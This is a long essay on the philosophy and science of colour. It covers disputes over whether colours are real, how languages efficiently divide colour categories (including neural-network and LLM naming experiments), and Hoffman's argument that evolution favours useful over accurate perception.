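The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that colours belong to the interaction between a perceiver and an object, as ways of seeing the object, rather than to the object or the mind alone. She wrote in The Brains Blog's *The Long Wrangle* that pink is "perceiver dependent but not merely mental". A review of her book *Outside Color* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that she takes perception to guide action and give only partial descriptions that depend on the perceiver's interests. It also reports that, on her reading of the evidence, colour vision is a set of capacities for using wavelength to help people see objects, not a separate system that assigns colours to surfaces. Rosenqvist (2023), in *Philosophy of Color*, describes a related argument by Kathleen Akins and Martin Hahn, who point out that colour vision lets people perceive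 shape, depth, motion and texture faster and more accurately. If that is its purpose, seeing a grey patch as darker against a pale background need not be an error, because the exaggerated contrast makes the patch easier to see.

Rosenqvist notes that this view conflicts with ordinary speech, because people say that blueberries are blue, not that they see blueberries "blue-ly". A more serious problem is that useful ideas can be mistaken. In *Perceptual Pragmatism and the Naturalized Ontology of Color*, Chirimuuta (2017) argues that usefulness should replace correspondence with the world as the standard for correct perception. In her blog post she extends this to existence, and suggests that pink is real if seeing things as pink helps with some activity. But the idea that a push wears off also helps people, and it is still mistaken. We also need to explain why it helps to see ripe strawberries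 as red. The obvious explanation is that they reflect light differently from unripe ones, which is a fact about strawberries.

### Which chip is pure green

The best-known argument against colours in objects is that people with normal vision disagree about them. Pure green, or "unique green", looks neither bluish nor yellowish. Byrne and Hilbert cite a 1968 experiment by Leo Hurvich and colleagues in which 50 people located it at wavelengths from 490 to 520 nanometres. A difference of 15 nanometres is enough to make a light look distinctly bluish or yellowish. Light at 505 nanometres would therefore look pure green to someone who chose that wavelength, bluish to the person who chose 520 and yellowish to the person who chose 490.

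These differences have biological causes. People have different amounts of yellow pigment in the lens and retina. The lens also yellows with age, which makes purple things look redder, and one person's two eyes can differ. In a colour-matching study, 50 men fell into two broad groups according to which version of a gene for the long-wavelength cone they had. The two versions produce pigments whose peak sensitivities are about 5 nanometres apart. Watkins and Shech add that an estimated 12% of women have a fourth type of cone, though only a few of them see more colours as a result.

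Hardin imagines a row of colour chips that runs from blue-green to green, each seen against dark grey in northern daylight. You choose one as pure green, and your colleague chooses another. Hardin argues that only a convention could decide between you. A vote wouldn't help, because no chip would get a majority. Scientists use a "standard observer", but it is an average constructed for practical purposes, and most people's eyes differ from it. Hardin concludes that neither chip is really pure green, and that if no object has an exact shade, no object has a colour.

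Byrne and Hilbert reply that one of you may be right even if nobody can ever find out who. On their view, people often misperceive exact shades but usually see correctly that a green thing is green. They compare this with aniseikonia, a fairly common condition in which the two eyes form images of different sizes. People who have it misjudge whether a surface is facing them squarely, but nobody infers from this that surfaces have no orientation.

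A carpenter can check the orientation of a surface with a set square, however, and Byrne and Hilbert admit that there is no such check for pure green. They answer that this is like having good reason to think Professor Plum was murdered without having good reason to accuse anyone in particular. But a body is evidence of the murder, and Hardin doubts that there is any pure green chip to find. In a later paper, which Watkins and Shech describe, Byrne and Hilbert imagine creatures called Thermoms, with built-in thermometers. When one Thermom registers 78 degrees, others register 77 or 79. There may be a correct calibration, perhaps the one their ancestors had, even if no Thermom can discover it. Watkins and Shech sympathise with Byrne and Hilbert's conclusion but observe that the story gives little reason to think a correct calibration exists. The story also seems convincing partly because we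 can measure temperature in other ways.

Cohen argues instead that if nothing favours your choice over your colleague's, we should accept both. The easiest way is to treat colour as a relation between an object, a perceiver and the viewing conditions. The chip is then pure green for you and bluish green for your colleague, much as a stair can be high for a toddler and low for an adult. We must then give up the belief that nothing can be two different colours all over at once. It is unclear how firmly people believe that colours are independent of perceivers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments, discussed by Zed Adams and Nat Hansen, in which people divided about equally between relational and non-relational views of colour.

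The physicalist and the relationalist are closer than they seem. Byrne and Hilbert already accept that goldfish and people can see different colours in the same surface without either being wrong, because every surface belongs to infinitely many types of reflectance. They could say the same about two people whose cones differ. Each person's eyes group reflectance curves slightly differently, and the chip really belongs to both groups. Nothing settles which group the words "pure green" refer to. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin has proposed a version of physicalism like this, in which colours are relative to individual observers.

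Watkins and Shech reach a similar result by separating exact colours from broad ones. Someone can believe every stick has an exact length without believing there is always a fact about whether it is long. In their view, two objects have the same exact colour only if no observer, human or animal, would see a difference between them in any light. By this test, the two surfaces in the table have different exact colours, although both are yellow in even light. You and your colleague can agree about which chips match and still disagree about which one is pure green. The test makes exact colours objective, but almost as detailed as reflectance curves. The broad colours that people usually talk about depend on human interests and eyes.

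### Mixtures of hues

Hardin also objects to physicalism because reflectance curves don't seem to be related to each other in the ways colours are. Purple looks more like blue than like green. Every orange looks both reddish and yellowish, whereas one shade of yellow looks neither reddish nor greenish. Nothing about the curves of orange objects corresponds to a mixture of red and yellow.

Byrne and Hilbert reply that people see objects as having proportions of four basic hues, which they define by the effects of light on the cones. In their simplified version, a surface has some red if, in even light, it stimulates the L cones more than the M cones, and some green if it stimulates the M cones more. It has some yellow if L + M is greater than S, and some blue if L + M is less than S. For both surfaces in the table, L equals M, L + M is 2.4 and S is 0.6, so both are pure yellow. An orange surface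 might be 60% red and 40% yellow. Purple resembles blue because both contain blue, while pure green contains none.

Several philosophers, including Allen and Adam Pautz, have criticised this proposal. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes recent challenges to the objection that the proposal was meant to answer. In 2019 Wayne Wright reviewed experiments on colour appearance and concluded that the four pure hues don't have the fundamental role that both sides had given them. Mohan Matthen argued in 2020 that the visual system contrasts red with green and blue with yellow to make colours easier to tell apart, not to report something about surfaces. If he is right, where pure green lies for a particular person reveals nothing about the outside world.

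This helps physicalists, because they no longer have to find the structure of the four hues in reflectance curves. It also undermines Byrne and Hilbert's claim that one person's choice of pure green may be the correct one, and their reply, which relies on that structure. A physicalist can give up both and still hold that surfaces belong to the groups that human cones pick out.

Critics also question the physicalists' argument from constancy. Chirimuuta's *Reflectance Realism and Colour Constancy* examines whether colour science supports identifying colours with reflectances, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her among the critics who say that rival theories can explain constancy too. For example, relationalists can say that a tomato tends to look red to people in many kinds of light. Constancy is therefore good evidence that vision tracks some property of surfaces, but weaker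 evidence that colour is that property.

Edward Averill objected that the physicalist's groups are arbitrary. If human eyes changed slightly, some yellow things would begin to look red while others still looked yellow, although none had changed physically. A physicalist can answer that people would then be picking out different groups, and that each surface would still belong to the old ones. That answer is consistent, but it leaves open whether groups that matter only to creatures with our eyes are real.

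### Colours and poisons

Byrne and Hilbert compare colours to what humans can digest, a category that depends on human bodies but is a proper subject for biology. Being poisonous to humans is a similar property, and nobody thinks that its dependence on human bodies makes poison an illusion. Cyanide stops cells from using oxygen, some snake venoms paralyse muscles, and carbon monoxide displaces oxygen in the blood. A chemist who had never heard of humans would have no reason to group these substances together. What is poisonous also varies between species, since slugs eat death cap mushrooms that would kill a person, and between individuals, since peanuts harm people who are allergic to them.

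Human bodies determine which substances count as poisonous to humans, but a death cap is one of them because of its chemistry, which would have been the same if humans had never evolved. Byrne and Hilbert say the same about rubies, which would still have had the type of reflectance we call red. Dependence on the perceiver therefore doesn't show that a colour is unreal. It does mean we should expect disagreement about borderline cases and may have to say whose eyes we are talking about.

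Colours differ from poisons in that they have few effects except through being seen, whereas a death cap kills even people who believe it is harmless. Even the heat of a black roof in the sun isn't strictly an effect of its colour. About half the energy in sunlight is infrared, which people can't see, so two roofs can be the same black while one reflects more infrared and stays cooler. An engineer predicting a roof's temperature needs to know its reflectance in the infrared as well as in visible light.

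Colours are projectible. Someone who sees a red tomato in the garden can predict that it will look red in the kitchen, that other people will pick it out from green ones, and that it is probably ripe. These predictions sometimes fail, as under unusual lighting, but they are far more accurate than chance.

Colours can also explain what animals do. Watkins and Shech describe a flower that looks plain yellow to us but has a centre that looks different to bees, which can see ultraviolet light. The centre is a target for bees looking for nectar. Biologists treat this pattern as real, although human eyes can't detect it, because it helps explain where the bees go. Bees are not sensitive to the reddest light that people see, but scientists from a species with eyes like theirs would need the category "red" to explain why human drivers stop at traffic lights.

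## How languages divide up colours

Isaac Newton counted seven colours in the rainbow, partly to match the seven notes of the musical scale. Nothing in the light marks where green ends and blue begins. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, while many languages have a single word for everything English speakers call green or blue. So even if tomatoes really are red, as Byrne and Hilbert believe, people may have invented the boundaries between red and neighbouring colours.

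### The World Color Survey

In 1969 the American anthropologists Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared the colour words of 20 languages and found strong consistencies, as Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues recount in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (2020). Berlin and Kay concluded that languages draw their basic colour words from eleven categories: black, white, red, green, yellow, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and grey. Languages differ in how many of these categories have their own word, but they tend to gain the words in a similar order. A language with only three basic terms usually has one for dark colours, one for pale colours and one for reddish colours. Words for green and yellow tend to come next, followed by blue.

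Most of the people Berlin and Kay interviewed lived near San Francisco and also spoke English, which may have made their answers more alike. Berlin, Kay and their colleagues later organised the World Color Survey, which covered 110 unwritten languages of non-industrialised societies. Speakers of each language named 330 coloured chips, of which 320 covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness and ten ran from black through grey to white. *Semantic Context Matters* (2026) cites work by Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown, who found that a limited set of naming patterns recurs across languages.

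People within a single community can agree much less about colour names. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* describes interviews with the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. On average, a person could name only about half of 23 coloured tiles, and each tile received about eight different names. Yet when someone used one word for a group of tiles, the group fell entirely within one of the widespread categories 74% of the time. No one had words for all of these categories, but different people had words for different ones.

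### Complexity and accuracy

To judge a set of colour words, we need to measure how simple it is and how accurately it communicates colours. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) uses the information bottleneck, a method from information theory. It balances simplicity against error, much as minimum description length does, but it applies to messages between a speaker and a listener.

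A simple example uses a palette of eight colours, arranged in a circle so that each resembles its two neighbours. People mention all eight equally often, so it takes three bits to identify one. The speaker's idea of a colour is slightly vague. When she thinks of a particular colour, the probability is one half that she saw exactly that colour, and one quarter for each of its neighbours. Her meaning is this spread of probabilities, and she has to express it in one word.

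The complexity of a naming scheme is the number of bits a word carries about the speaker's meaning. Its accuracy is the number of bits the word carries about the colour itself. If one word covers every colour, both are zero. With two words, each covering four neighbouring colours, hearing a word halves the number of possible meanings, so the complexity is one bit. The listener can rule out two of the eight colours and gives the other six probabilities of 1/16, 3/16, 4/16, 4/16, 3/16 and 1/16. The listener's uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 2.41, so the accuracy is 0.59 bits.

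| Naming scheme | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for all eight colours | 0 | 0 |
| Two words, each for four neighbours | 1 | 0.59 |
| Two words, alternating round the circle | 1 | 0 |
| Four words, each for two neighbours | 2 | 1.19 |
| Eight words | 3 | 1.50 |

The alternating scheme is useless because every colour's neighbours have the other name. A slightly vague speaker might have seen a colour with either name, so all eight colours remain equally likely to the listener. But this scheme is no more complex than the sensible one. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) point out in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* that if every meaning always gets the same word, complexity depends only on how often people use each word. The shape of the categories affects only accuracy.

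For each level of complexity there is a highest possible accuracy, and these maximum values form a curve that no naming scheme can rise above. At one bit, the curve is somewhat higher than 0.59, because words with overlapping ranges can do better than words with sharp edges. To choose a point on the curve, one minimises

complexity − β × accuracy,

where β is how much a bit of accuracy is worth. Of the schemes in the table, the single word is best if β is 1.5, four words are best if it is 2, and eight words are best if it is 4.

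### How close languages come to the limit

Zaslavsky and colleagues applied this method to the World Color Survey and to American English. They placed the 330 chips in a standard colour space, where distance approximates how different two colours look, and treated each meaning as a blurred region around a chip. They then found the best-fitting value of β for each language. On average, languages fell short of the limit by only 0.18 bits. A rival model that measured complexity by the number of colour words gave an average shortfall of 0.70 bits.

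Languages also put their categories in similar places to the optimal systems. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average difference was 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the rival model. Changing β alone changes the number, position and precision of the categories. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, a longer paper by the same researchers, attributes much of the variation between languages to small changes in β.

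Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated how often people need to mention each colour from the naming data themselves, which might seem to guarantee that the method would succeed. However, they averaged these estimates over many languages and tested the model on languages they had left out. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik add that an estimate based on how often colour words occur in English text worked equally well.

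A study compared Nafaanra, a language spoken in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, at two times 40 years apart. The language had gained more and finer colour terms but stayed close to the limit on efficiency. If efficiency made no difference to how languages change, Nafaanra could easily have drifted away from that limit. This is better evidence than data from a single point in time, though it comes from only one language.

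### Neural networks that name colours

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, had already shown that the same balance can arise without human speakers. They trained pairs of networks to play a game in which one network received a target colour and sent a single word to the other, which had to pick the target from two colours. The networks had 1,024 words available, enough to give every chip its own name, and the training did not reward a small vocabulary.

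The pairs that learned the game nevertheless developed systems with complexities between 0.84 and 2.8 bits, almost exactly the range of the surveyed languages. These systems were also close to the limit. At one level of difficulty, the best pair succeeded 98.79% of the time with a complexity of 2.68 bits. The researchers also made naming schemes by grouping similar colours, which needed at least 3.75 bits to succeed every time. The best pair therefore used about one bit less, but made a mistake in roughly one of every 80 games.

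Chaabouni and colleagues attribute this to words being discrete. When they let the networks train with messages that blended several words, the systems became more complex, and those with the most continuous messages were clearly less efficient. The experiment shows that efficient naming doesn't require a human brain. But the networks received the colours as coordinates in the same human-based colour space, so the boundaries might not suit a bee, for which the distances between colours are different.

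### Efficient systems that nobody uses

Colours can be named efficiently in many different ways, which makes the boundaries in human languages easier to dismiss as inventions than if there were only one efficient system at each level of complexity. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) made 800 artificial systems by choosing between three and ten colour chips at random as the best examples of categories, and naming every other chip according to how close it was to each of them. All the systems were highly efficient, but 38% were quite unlike any language in the survey, and even these tended to be more efficient than real languages.

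This shows that efficiency can't be the whole reason languages put their colour boundaries where they do. It doesn't mean that people would do better to adopt the artificial systems, because real naming data include slips and disagreements between speakers, which the artificial systems don't have.

Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the way people pass on languages explains the rest. In their simulation, each pair of networks learned colour names from examples produced by the previous pair, communicated about colours in a game, and then produced 300 examples for the next pair. When the simulation started with the efficient but unfamiliar systems, this process made them more like human languages, and their average difference from the nearest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25. Learning without communication tended to produce systems that were too simple, including about 6% that had one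 word for everything, while communication without repeated learning produced systems that were too complex.

The theoretically best colour system looks clearly different from real ones only for languages with three colour terms. In the simulation, most three-term systems resembled those of real languages, and a smaller group resembled the theoretically best one. People may therefore have settled on a slightly worse system because it was easier to reach.

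Researchers disagree about whether both learning and communication are necessary. Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, argue that learning alone can be enough if learners expect colours to group in the same way as the meanings speakers want to convey. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik say that most explanations of this kind show only how a pattern could have arisen, not how it did.

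Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, ran a similar experiment with two large language models, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3.3. Each round, a model learned invented colour words from examples and produced the examples for the next round. The naming systems started out random and became more efficient. A later version of the paper, *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, reports that only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the full range of human trade-offs, while the other models tested ended up with simple systems. Invented words make it harder for a model to copy an existing language, but these models had already learned from vast amounts of human writing, so they are weaker evidence than networks that start untrained.

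Models trained on pictures and text agree with people more about typical colours than about colours in general. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) compared six small models with data on human colour naming. The models scored between 83% and 100% on 111 typical chips, but 64% to 83% on the full set of 330. In a larger test with free answers, the models shared 21 colour terms, which made up about two-thirds of their responses. People also agree with each other more about typical colours. English speakers readily agree that a ripe tomato is red, but they may argue about whether a turquoise scarf is green or blue.

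### Whether good categories have a shape

A realist about boundaries might look for a property that natural categories have and artificial ones lack. The best-known candidate is convexity. A category is convex if, whenever it includes two colours, it also includes every colour between them. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts in general are convex, and Gerhard Jäger found that the categories in the World Color Survey are convex.

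However, convexity rules out too few systems. Carlsson and colleagues' random systems were also highly convex, including those unlike any human language. So were systems that divided the colour chart into vertical stripes by hue, ignoring lightness. The stripes were easy to learn but not especially efficient. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, show that neither convexity nor efficiency implies the other. According to Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, they also found that efficiency distinguishes real colour systems from hypothetical variants better than convexity does.

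How closely efficiency and convexity go together depends partly on what people talk about. Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity*, found a correlation of only 0.298 between them in colour naming. They then invented simpler worlds and varied how often speakers needed each meaning. The correlation was usually above 0.75 when speakers needed all meanings equally often. But it was −0.946 in one world where speakers needed two identical meanings, at opposite ends of the range, far more often than the others, because the most efficient systems there had categories with gaps in the middle.

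Who people talk to may also affect their colour categories. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) taught networks English colour words and then had them play a colour game. With one regular partner, a speaker network succeeded 94% of the time, but its categories became scattered, with a convexity score of 0.24. Apparently the partners had developed private conventions. With 30 partners, the convexity score rose to 0.31, close to the 0.32 of human speakers, and the success rate was still 92%. Compact categories are easier to share with strangers, but two partners who know each other's habits can communicate without them.

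### Three ways to read the evidence

Realists can point out that much of this doesn't depend on anyone's choice. Given how different the colours look and how often people need to mention them, it is a mathematical fact which of two equally complex naming schemes is more accurate. The alternating scheme would be useless to any community with the vagueness assumed in the example. This supports the view that some ways of grouping colours are objectively better than others, at least for creatures with eyes like ours, but not the view that the English boundary between green and blue is the correct one. If efficiency made a boundary real, the boundaries in hundreds of efficient systems that nobody uses would be real too.

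Conventionalists think colour boundaries are like the rule about which side of the road to drive on. The philosopher David Lewis, whose work on signalling inspired many of these colour games, analysed conventions as solutions to coordination problems that have more than one solution. Drivers need to keep to the same side, but either side will do. People who share a language need to use "blue" in roughly the same way, though they could all have used it for green things as well. This view explains how languages can differ without their speakers being wrong. It explains less well why languages resemble each other so much. If people were free to choose any efficient system, we would expect to find more of the unfamiliar ones.

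A pluralist holds that different languages pick out different groups of colours, all of which exist. An English speaker who calls a chip blue and someone whose language has one word for green and blue are both right, just as Jones and Brown can both be right about the pattern in a series of dots. The two speakers would disagree only if one of them said that there are exactly seven colours, or exactly eleven. Similarly, a bilingual person who moves a chip into a different category when she changes language hasn't changed her mind about its colour. *Bilinguals exhibit semantic convergence while maintaining near-optimal efficiency* examines people whose two languages have different category boundaries. As its title indicates, their two systems grow more alike but remain close to optimally efficient.

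An obvious objection is that pluralism counts too many groups as real, since it implies that the alternating groups exist too. Pluralists can accept that these groups exist and still explain why nobody names them, because on their view efficiency determines which groups deserve names, not which exist. A listener who hears that a colour is blue can rule out most of the chart, but one who hears that it belongs to an alternating group learns nothing about which colour the speaker saw.

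Pluralism seems the best of the three readings for the categories, but conventionalism is largely right about their exact edges. Two chips on either side of the line between green and blue may differ no more in the light they reflect than two neighbouring greens do. The important change at the line is in what people call the colour, as when a hill becomes a mountain at 3,000 feet.

### What a community needs to talk about

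Some apparent conventions may be responses to local needs. Suppose that people mention four of the eight colours in the palette nine times out of ten and, for simplicity, that each word has an exact meaning. If one word covers those four colours and another covers the rest, the listener gets only 0.47 bits from each use, because people nearly always use the first word. If one word instead covers two of the common colours and the other covers everything else, the listener gets 0.99 bits. A community that mostly mentioned other colours would get more information from a different boundary.

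In 2017 Edward Gibson and colleagues studied the Tsimane', who live by foraging and farming in the Bolivian Amazon. As Chaabouni and colleagues report, Gibson's team found that the Tsimane' used colour terms only to tell familiar artificial objects apart, whereas English speakers used them for objects of all kinds. People who make or buy many things that differ only in colour have more use for colour words than people who can ask for "the ripe fruit" or "the large pot". The team also found that, across the languages in the World Color Survey, people communicate more precisely about reds and yellows than about blues and greens. They linked this to evidence from photographs that the objects people pick out tend to have warmer colours than the background.

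Chaabouni and colleagues varied how similar the two colours in their game could be. Networks that had to make finer distinctions developed more complex colour-naming systems, though the effect was gradual and the systems stayed efficient. This could partly explain why some languages have more colour words than others.

Nobody yet knows how much of the variation between languages is due to local needs. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik note that the analyses they review all assume that every community has the same needs. If researchers could measure those needs separately, some systems that now seem equally good might turn out to be better for the people who use them. A conventionalist would then have less to explain, but a realist would still not have found a single correct set of boundaries, because needs also differ among speakers of the same language. A paint manufacturer, for example, may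 need to distinguish twenty shades that most people call white. *Semantic Context Matters* gives the examples of artists, manufacturers and web designers, who each have their own list of named colours.

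## Whether evolution favours useful perception over accurate perception

Animals differ in what they need to tell apart. Natural selection favours senses that help them survive and reproduce, whether or not those senses are accurate. The American cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that they almost certainly aren't. Eliminativists about colour say that tomatoes only seem to be red. Hoffman says the same about their shape and position, and he doubts that a tomato exists when nobody is looking.

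### Perception as a computer desktop

In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (2010), Mark, Marion and Hoffman compare perception to a computer desktop. A file may appear as a blue rectangle in the corner of the screen, but the file itself isn't blue, rectangular or in the corner of the computer. The icon makes the file easier to use by hiding how the computer works. In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash extend the comparison to everything people perceive, with space and time as the desktop and physical objects as the icons.

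Hoffman accepts that there is something behind the icons. Hoffman and Prakash say in *Objects of consciousness* (2014) that something in the world causes a person to see a lion, but that it almost surely doesn't resemble a lion. People should still run from lions, just as they should still be careful about which icons they drag to the bin. *Interfacing consciousness* (2024) gives a probability of "almost certainly zero" that an apple someone sees is really there, regardless of how anyone observes it.

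In *There will never be a theory of everything*, Hoffman gives the example of an Australian jewel beetle. The females are dimpled, glossy and brown, and males also try to mate with beer bottles that share these features. For thousands of years there were no bottles, so males reproduced successfully without being able to tell the two apart. This shows that a crude way of recognising things can be good enough for evolution. It doesn't show that the beetles perceive anything that isn't there, since the bottles really do have these features.

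### Two colours for a salty pool

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains Hoffman's reasoning with a frog whose eggs die if the water is too salty or not salty enough. Suppose the salinity of pools is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A pool's value to the frog is highest at 50 and falls in a straight line to zero at 0 and 100. The frog sees every pool as one of two colours and must choose between two pools.

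If red means "below 50" and green means "above 50", the colours don't help. Red and green pools are equally good on average, so the frog gets 0.5 of the maximum payoff whichever it chooses. If green means "25 to 75" and red means "outside that range", green pools are worth 0.75 on average and red ones 0.25. The frog can choose a green pool unless both are red, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average payoff is

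¾ × 0.75 + ¼ × 0.25 = 0.625.

No other two-colour scheme does better, and even a frog that could measure salinity exactly would get only 0.667. But the frog with the better colours can't tell which of two pools is saltier. Pools at 30 and 70 look the same to it. Hoffman and his colleagues count a perception as veridical, or accurate, only if it preserves the structure of the part of the world it represents, such as the order from fresh to salty. Of the two schemes, only the worse one is veridical by that definition.

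Hoffman's group found the same thing in evolutionary simulations. As Berke and colleagues describe them, the simulations start with creatures that assign colours at random to different amounts of a resource. Creatures that gather more leave more offspring, which inherit their parents' colours with occasional mutations. Over hundreds of generations, creatures whose colours tracked payoffs took over, and those whose colours tracked amounts nearly died out. This result depends on payoffs peaking at an intermediate amount. If more is always better, colours that track payoffs also reflect the order of the amounts.

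### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2021) supports the simulations with a theorem. The theorem compares two kinds of creature choosing between territories. Both have the same perceptions. For every state of the world, both know its payoff, how common it is and how likely it is to cause each perception. A "Truth" creature works out the most likely state behind each perception and looks up that state's payoff. A "Fitness-only" creature averages the payoffs of all the states that could be behind the perception, weighted by how likely each state is.

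In their example, three foods can each cause either of two perceptions, here called red and green.

| Food | Payoff | Share of all food | Chance of looking red | Chance of looking green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 20 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Fair | 4 | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Poor | 3 | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Red food is most likely to be fair, and green food is most likely to be poor. The Truth creature therefore always chooses red, which has an average payoff of 5. But one green item in five is excellent, which raises green's average payoff to 6.6, so the Fitness-only creature chooses green and leaves more offspring.

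The theorem concerns all possible payoffs and all possible ways of making some states commoner than others. If there are n possible perceptions, the probability that Fitness-only creatures drive Truth creatures to extinction is at least

(n − 3)/(n − 1).

The probability that Fitness-only creatures outcompete Truth creatures is at least zero when there are three possible perceptions, a third when there are four, 78% for ten and 98% for a hundred. The main step in the proof is that Fitness-only creatures, by definition, choose the territory with the highest average payoff, so Truth creatures can at best do equally well, and they usually do worse when they choose a different territory.

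The theorem's name is misleading, however, because both creatures see the same colours, so neither perceives the world more accurately than the other. The Fitness-only creature also needs the true probability of every state to calculate its averages. The Truth creature loses because it treats green food as certain to be poor when the chance is only 60%. This is a good reason to allow for uncertainty, but not to perceive the world falsely.

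Prakash and colleagues reply that they described both creatures as making inferences about the world only so that the two could compete on equal terms. They think that in real perception, creatures make inferences among their own representations, which need not correspond to anything outside. This may be true, but the theorem doesn't seem to support it, because the winning creature makes fuller use of the probabilities of states of the world.

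### Whether the better colours are false

Having a salinity between 25 and 75 is as much a fact about a pool as having one below 50. The frog with the better colours lacks some information about salinity, but it would be mistaken only if it assumed that two green pools were equally salty.

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objected that, on Hoffman's account, animals perceive payoffs accurately. Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019) prints part of their exchange. Hoffman and Singh (2012) had already argued that payoffs differ from truth, because a payoff depends on the organism, its condition and what it is doing as well as on the world. For example, grass is valuable to a hungry rabbit but worthless to a lion.

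The reply is correct, but it doesn't make the perception of payoffs false, just as it doesn't make people wrong to think that a death cap is poisonous. In the frog's case the reply doesn't even apply, because anyone with a salt meter can check whether a pool is between 25 and 75 without knowing anything about frogs. The frog's needs explain why it has a colour for that range, but the salt in the water determines which pools fall within the range.

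### How the payoffs are drawn

Hoffman's group also argues that payoffs hide far more than the order of amounts. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) examines whether structures in experience, such as orders and symmetries, also exist in the world. As Dalla Riva (2026) summarises the result in *Between Interface and Truth*, the probability that a payoff function preserves such a structure approaches zero as the number of states grows.

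To see why, suppose we assign 11 different payoffs at random to 11 levels of salinity. The chance that the payoffs always rise or always fall as salinity increases is about one in 20 million. But payoffs in nature are not assigned at random. A pool with a salinity of 51 is nearly as good for eggs as one at 50, because similar amounts of salt have similar effects on an egg.

The fitness-beats-truth theorem has the same weakness. Its formula comes from counting the possible pairings of the two creatures' favourite territories as if all were equally likely. Prakash and colleagues justify this by saying payoffs can be "pretty much arbitrary" and can jump from one state to the next. But when payoffs change smoothly, the two creatures mostly agree.

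Suppose the frog sees ten colours, each covering ten units of salinity. Pools between 40 and 60 have payoffs of at least 0.8, and pools outside that range have payoffs of at most 0.8. A Truth frog judges each colour by its most likely salinity. Wherever that falls within each band, the frog will prefer one of the two middle colours, as will a Fitness-only frog. If salinities within a band are about equally common, both colours have an average payoff of about 0.9, so the Truth frog loses almost nothing, yet the formula gives a 78% chance that it would go extinct.

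Prakash and colleagues are right that payoffs often peak in the middle. Animals can die of thirst or drown, and they need steady levels of salt and oxygen. But a payoff with a single peak is still smooth. It favours a frog that sees pools with salinities of 30 and 70 as the same colour, but not one that perceives salinity as having no order.

### Frogs that also have to eat

Berke and colleagues add that the frog eats fly larvae, the most nutritious of which live in fresh water. Suppose a pool's food value falls in a straight line from its maximum at a salinity of 0 to nothing at 100. The frog now has to use the same set of colours for both goals.

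| Colours | Payoff for eggs | Payoff for food | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, divided at 50 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.563 |
| Two, "25 to 75" and "outside" | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| Four equal bands, from fresh to salty | 0.625 | 0.656 | 0.641 |
| Four, matched to the payoff for eggs | 0.656 | 0.5 | 0.578 |

With two colours, the schemes do equally well if the frog looks for food and for places to lay eggs equally often. With four colours, the frog does better if they follow the order of salinity, because it can treat the two middle bands as good for eggs and the freshest band as good for food. Colours matched to what suits the eggs are slightly better for laying but useless for feeding, because each colour covers fresh and salty pools equally.

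Berke and colleagues tested this idea by adding goals to a simulation like Hoffman's. Their creatures saw each of 11 levels of a resource as one of two colours. In each simulation, 1,000 creatures evolved for 1,500 generations, and the researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each number of goals. The creatures always knew their current goal and could choose differently when it changed, but they couldn't change which colour they saw for each level. A colouring counted as veridical if it split the levels at a single point, and only about 1% of the possible colourings do this.

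With one goal, a veridical colouring became the most common in 8% of simulations, mostly when the best levels happened to be near one end. This rose to 12% with five goals, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. Veridical colourings could also usually win with only two goals if the goals were different enough. They won every time when the two sets of payoffs overlapped by about 10%, and 91% of the time when they overlapped by half. Berke and colleagues excluded payoffs that only rise or only fall; including them would have made it easier for veridical colourings to win.

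Their argument assumes that an animal's goals don't change how things look to it. If they did, the frog could see one set of colours when laying eggs and another when feeding. Visual illusions suggest that human perception is fairly inflexible, since two equal lines can still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. But psychologists disagree about how far this is true in general, so the argument is conditional. It also requires an animal to have more goals than features it can perceive, because otherwise each goal could have its own feature. Berke and colleagues accept that Hoffman may be right about a dung beetle, which perhaps has only one goal for its ball of dung.

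According to Berke and colleagues, Hoffman and Singh wrote in 2012 that "there is no principled reason why" having more goals should lead creatures to perceive accurately, but left the question open until someone had modelled it. Prakash and colleagues also argue that their theorem still holds when payoffs change, because at any moment both creatures face the same payoffs. That is true, but in the theorem the perceptions are fixed and the creatures differ only in how they choose, so it doesn't show which perceptions would evolve.

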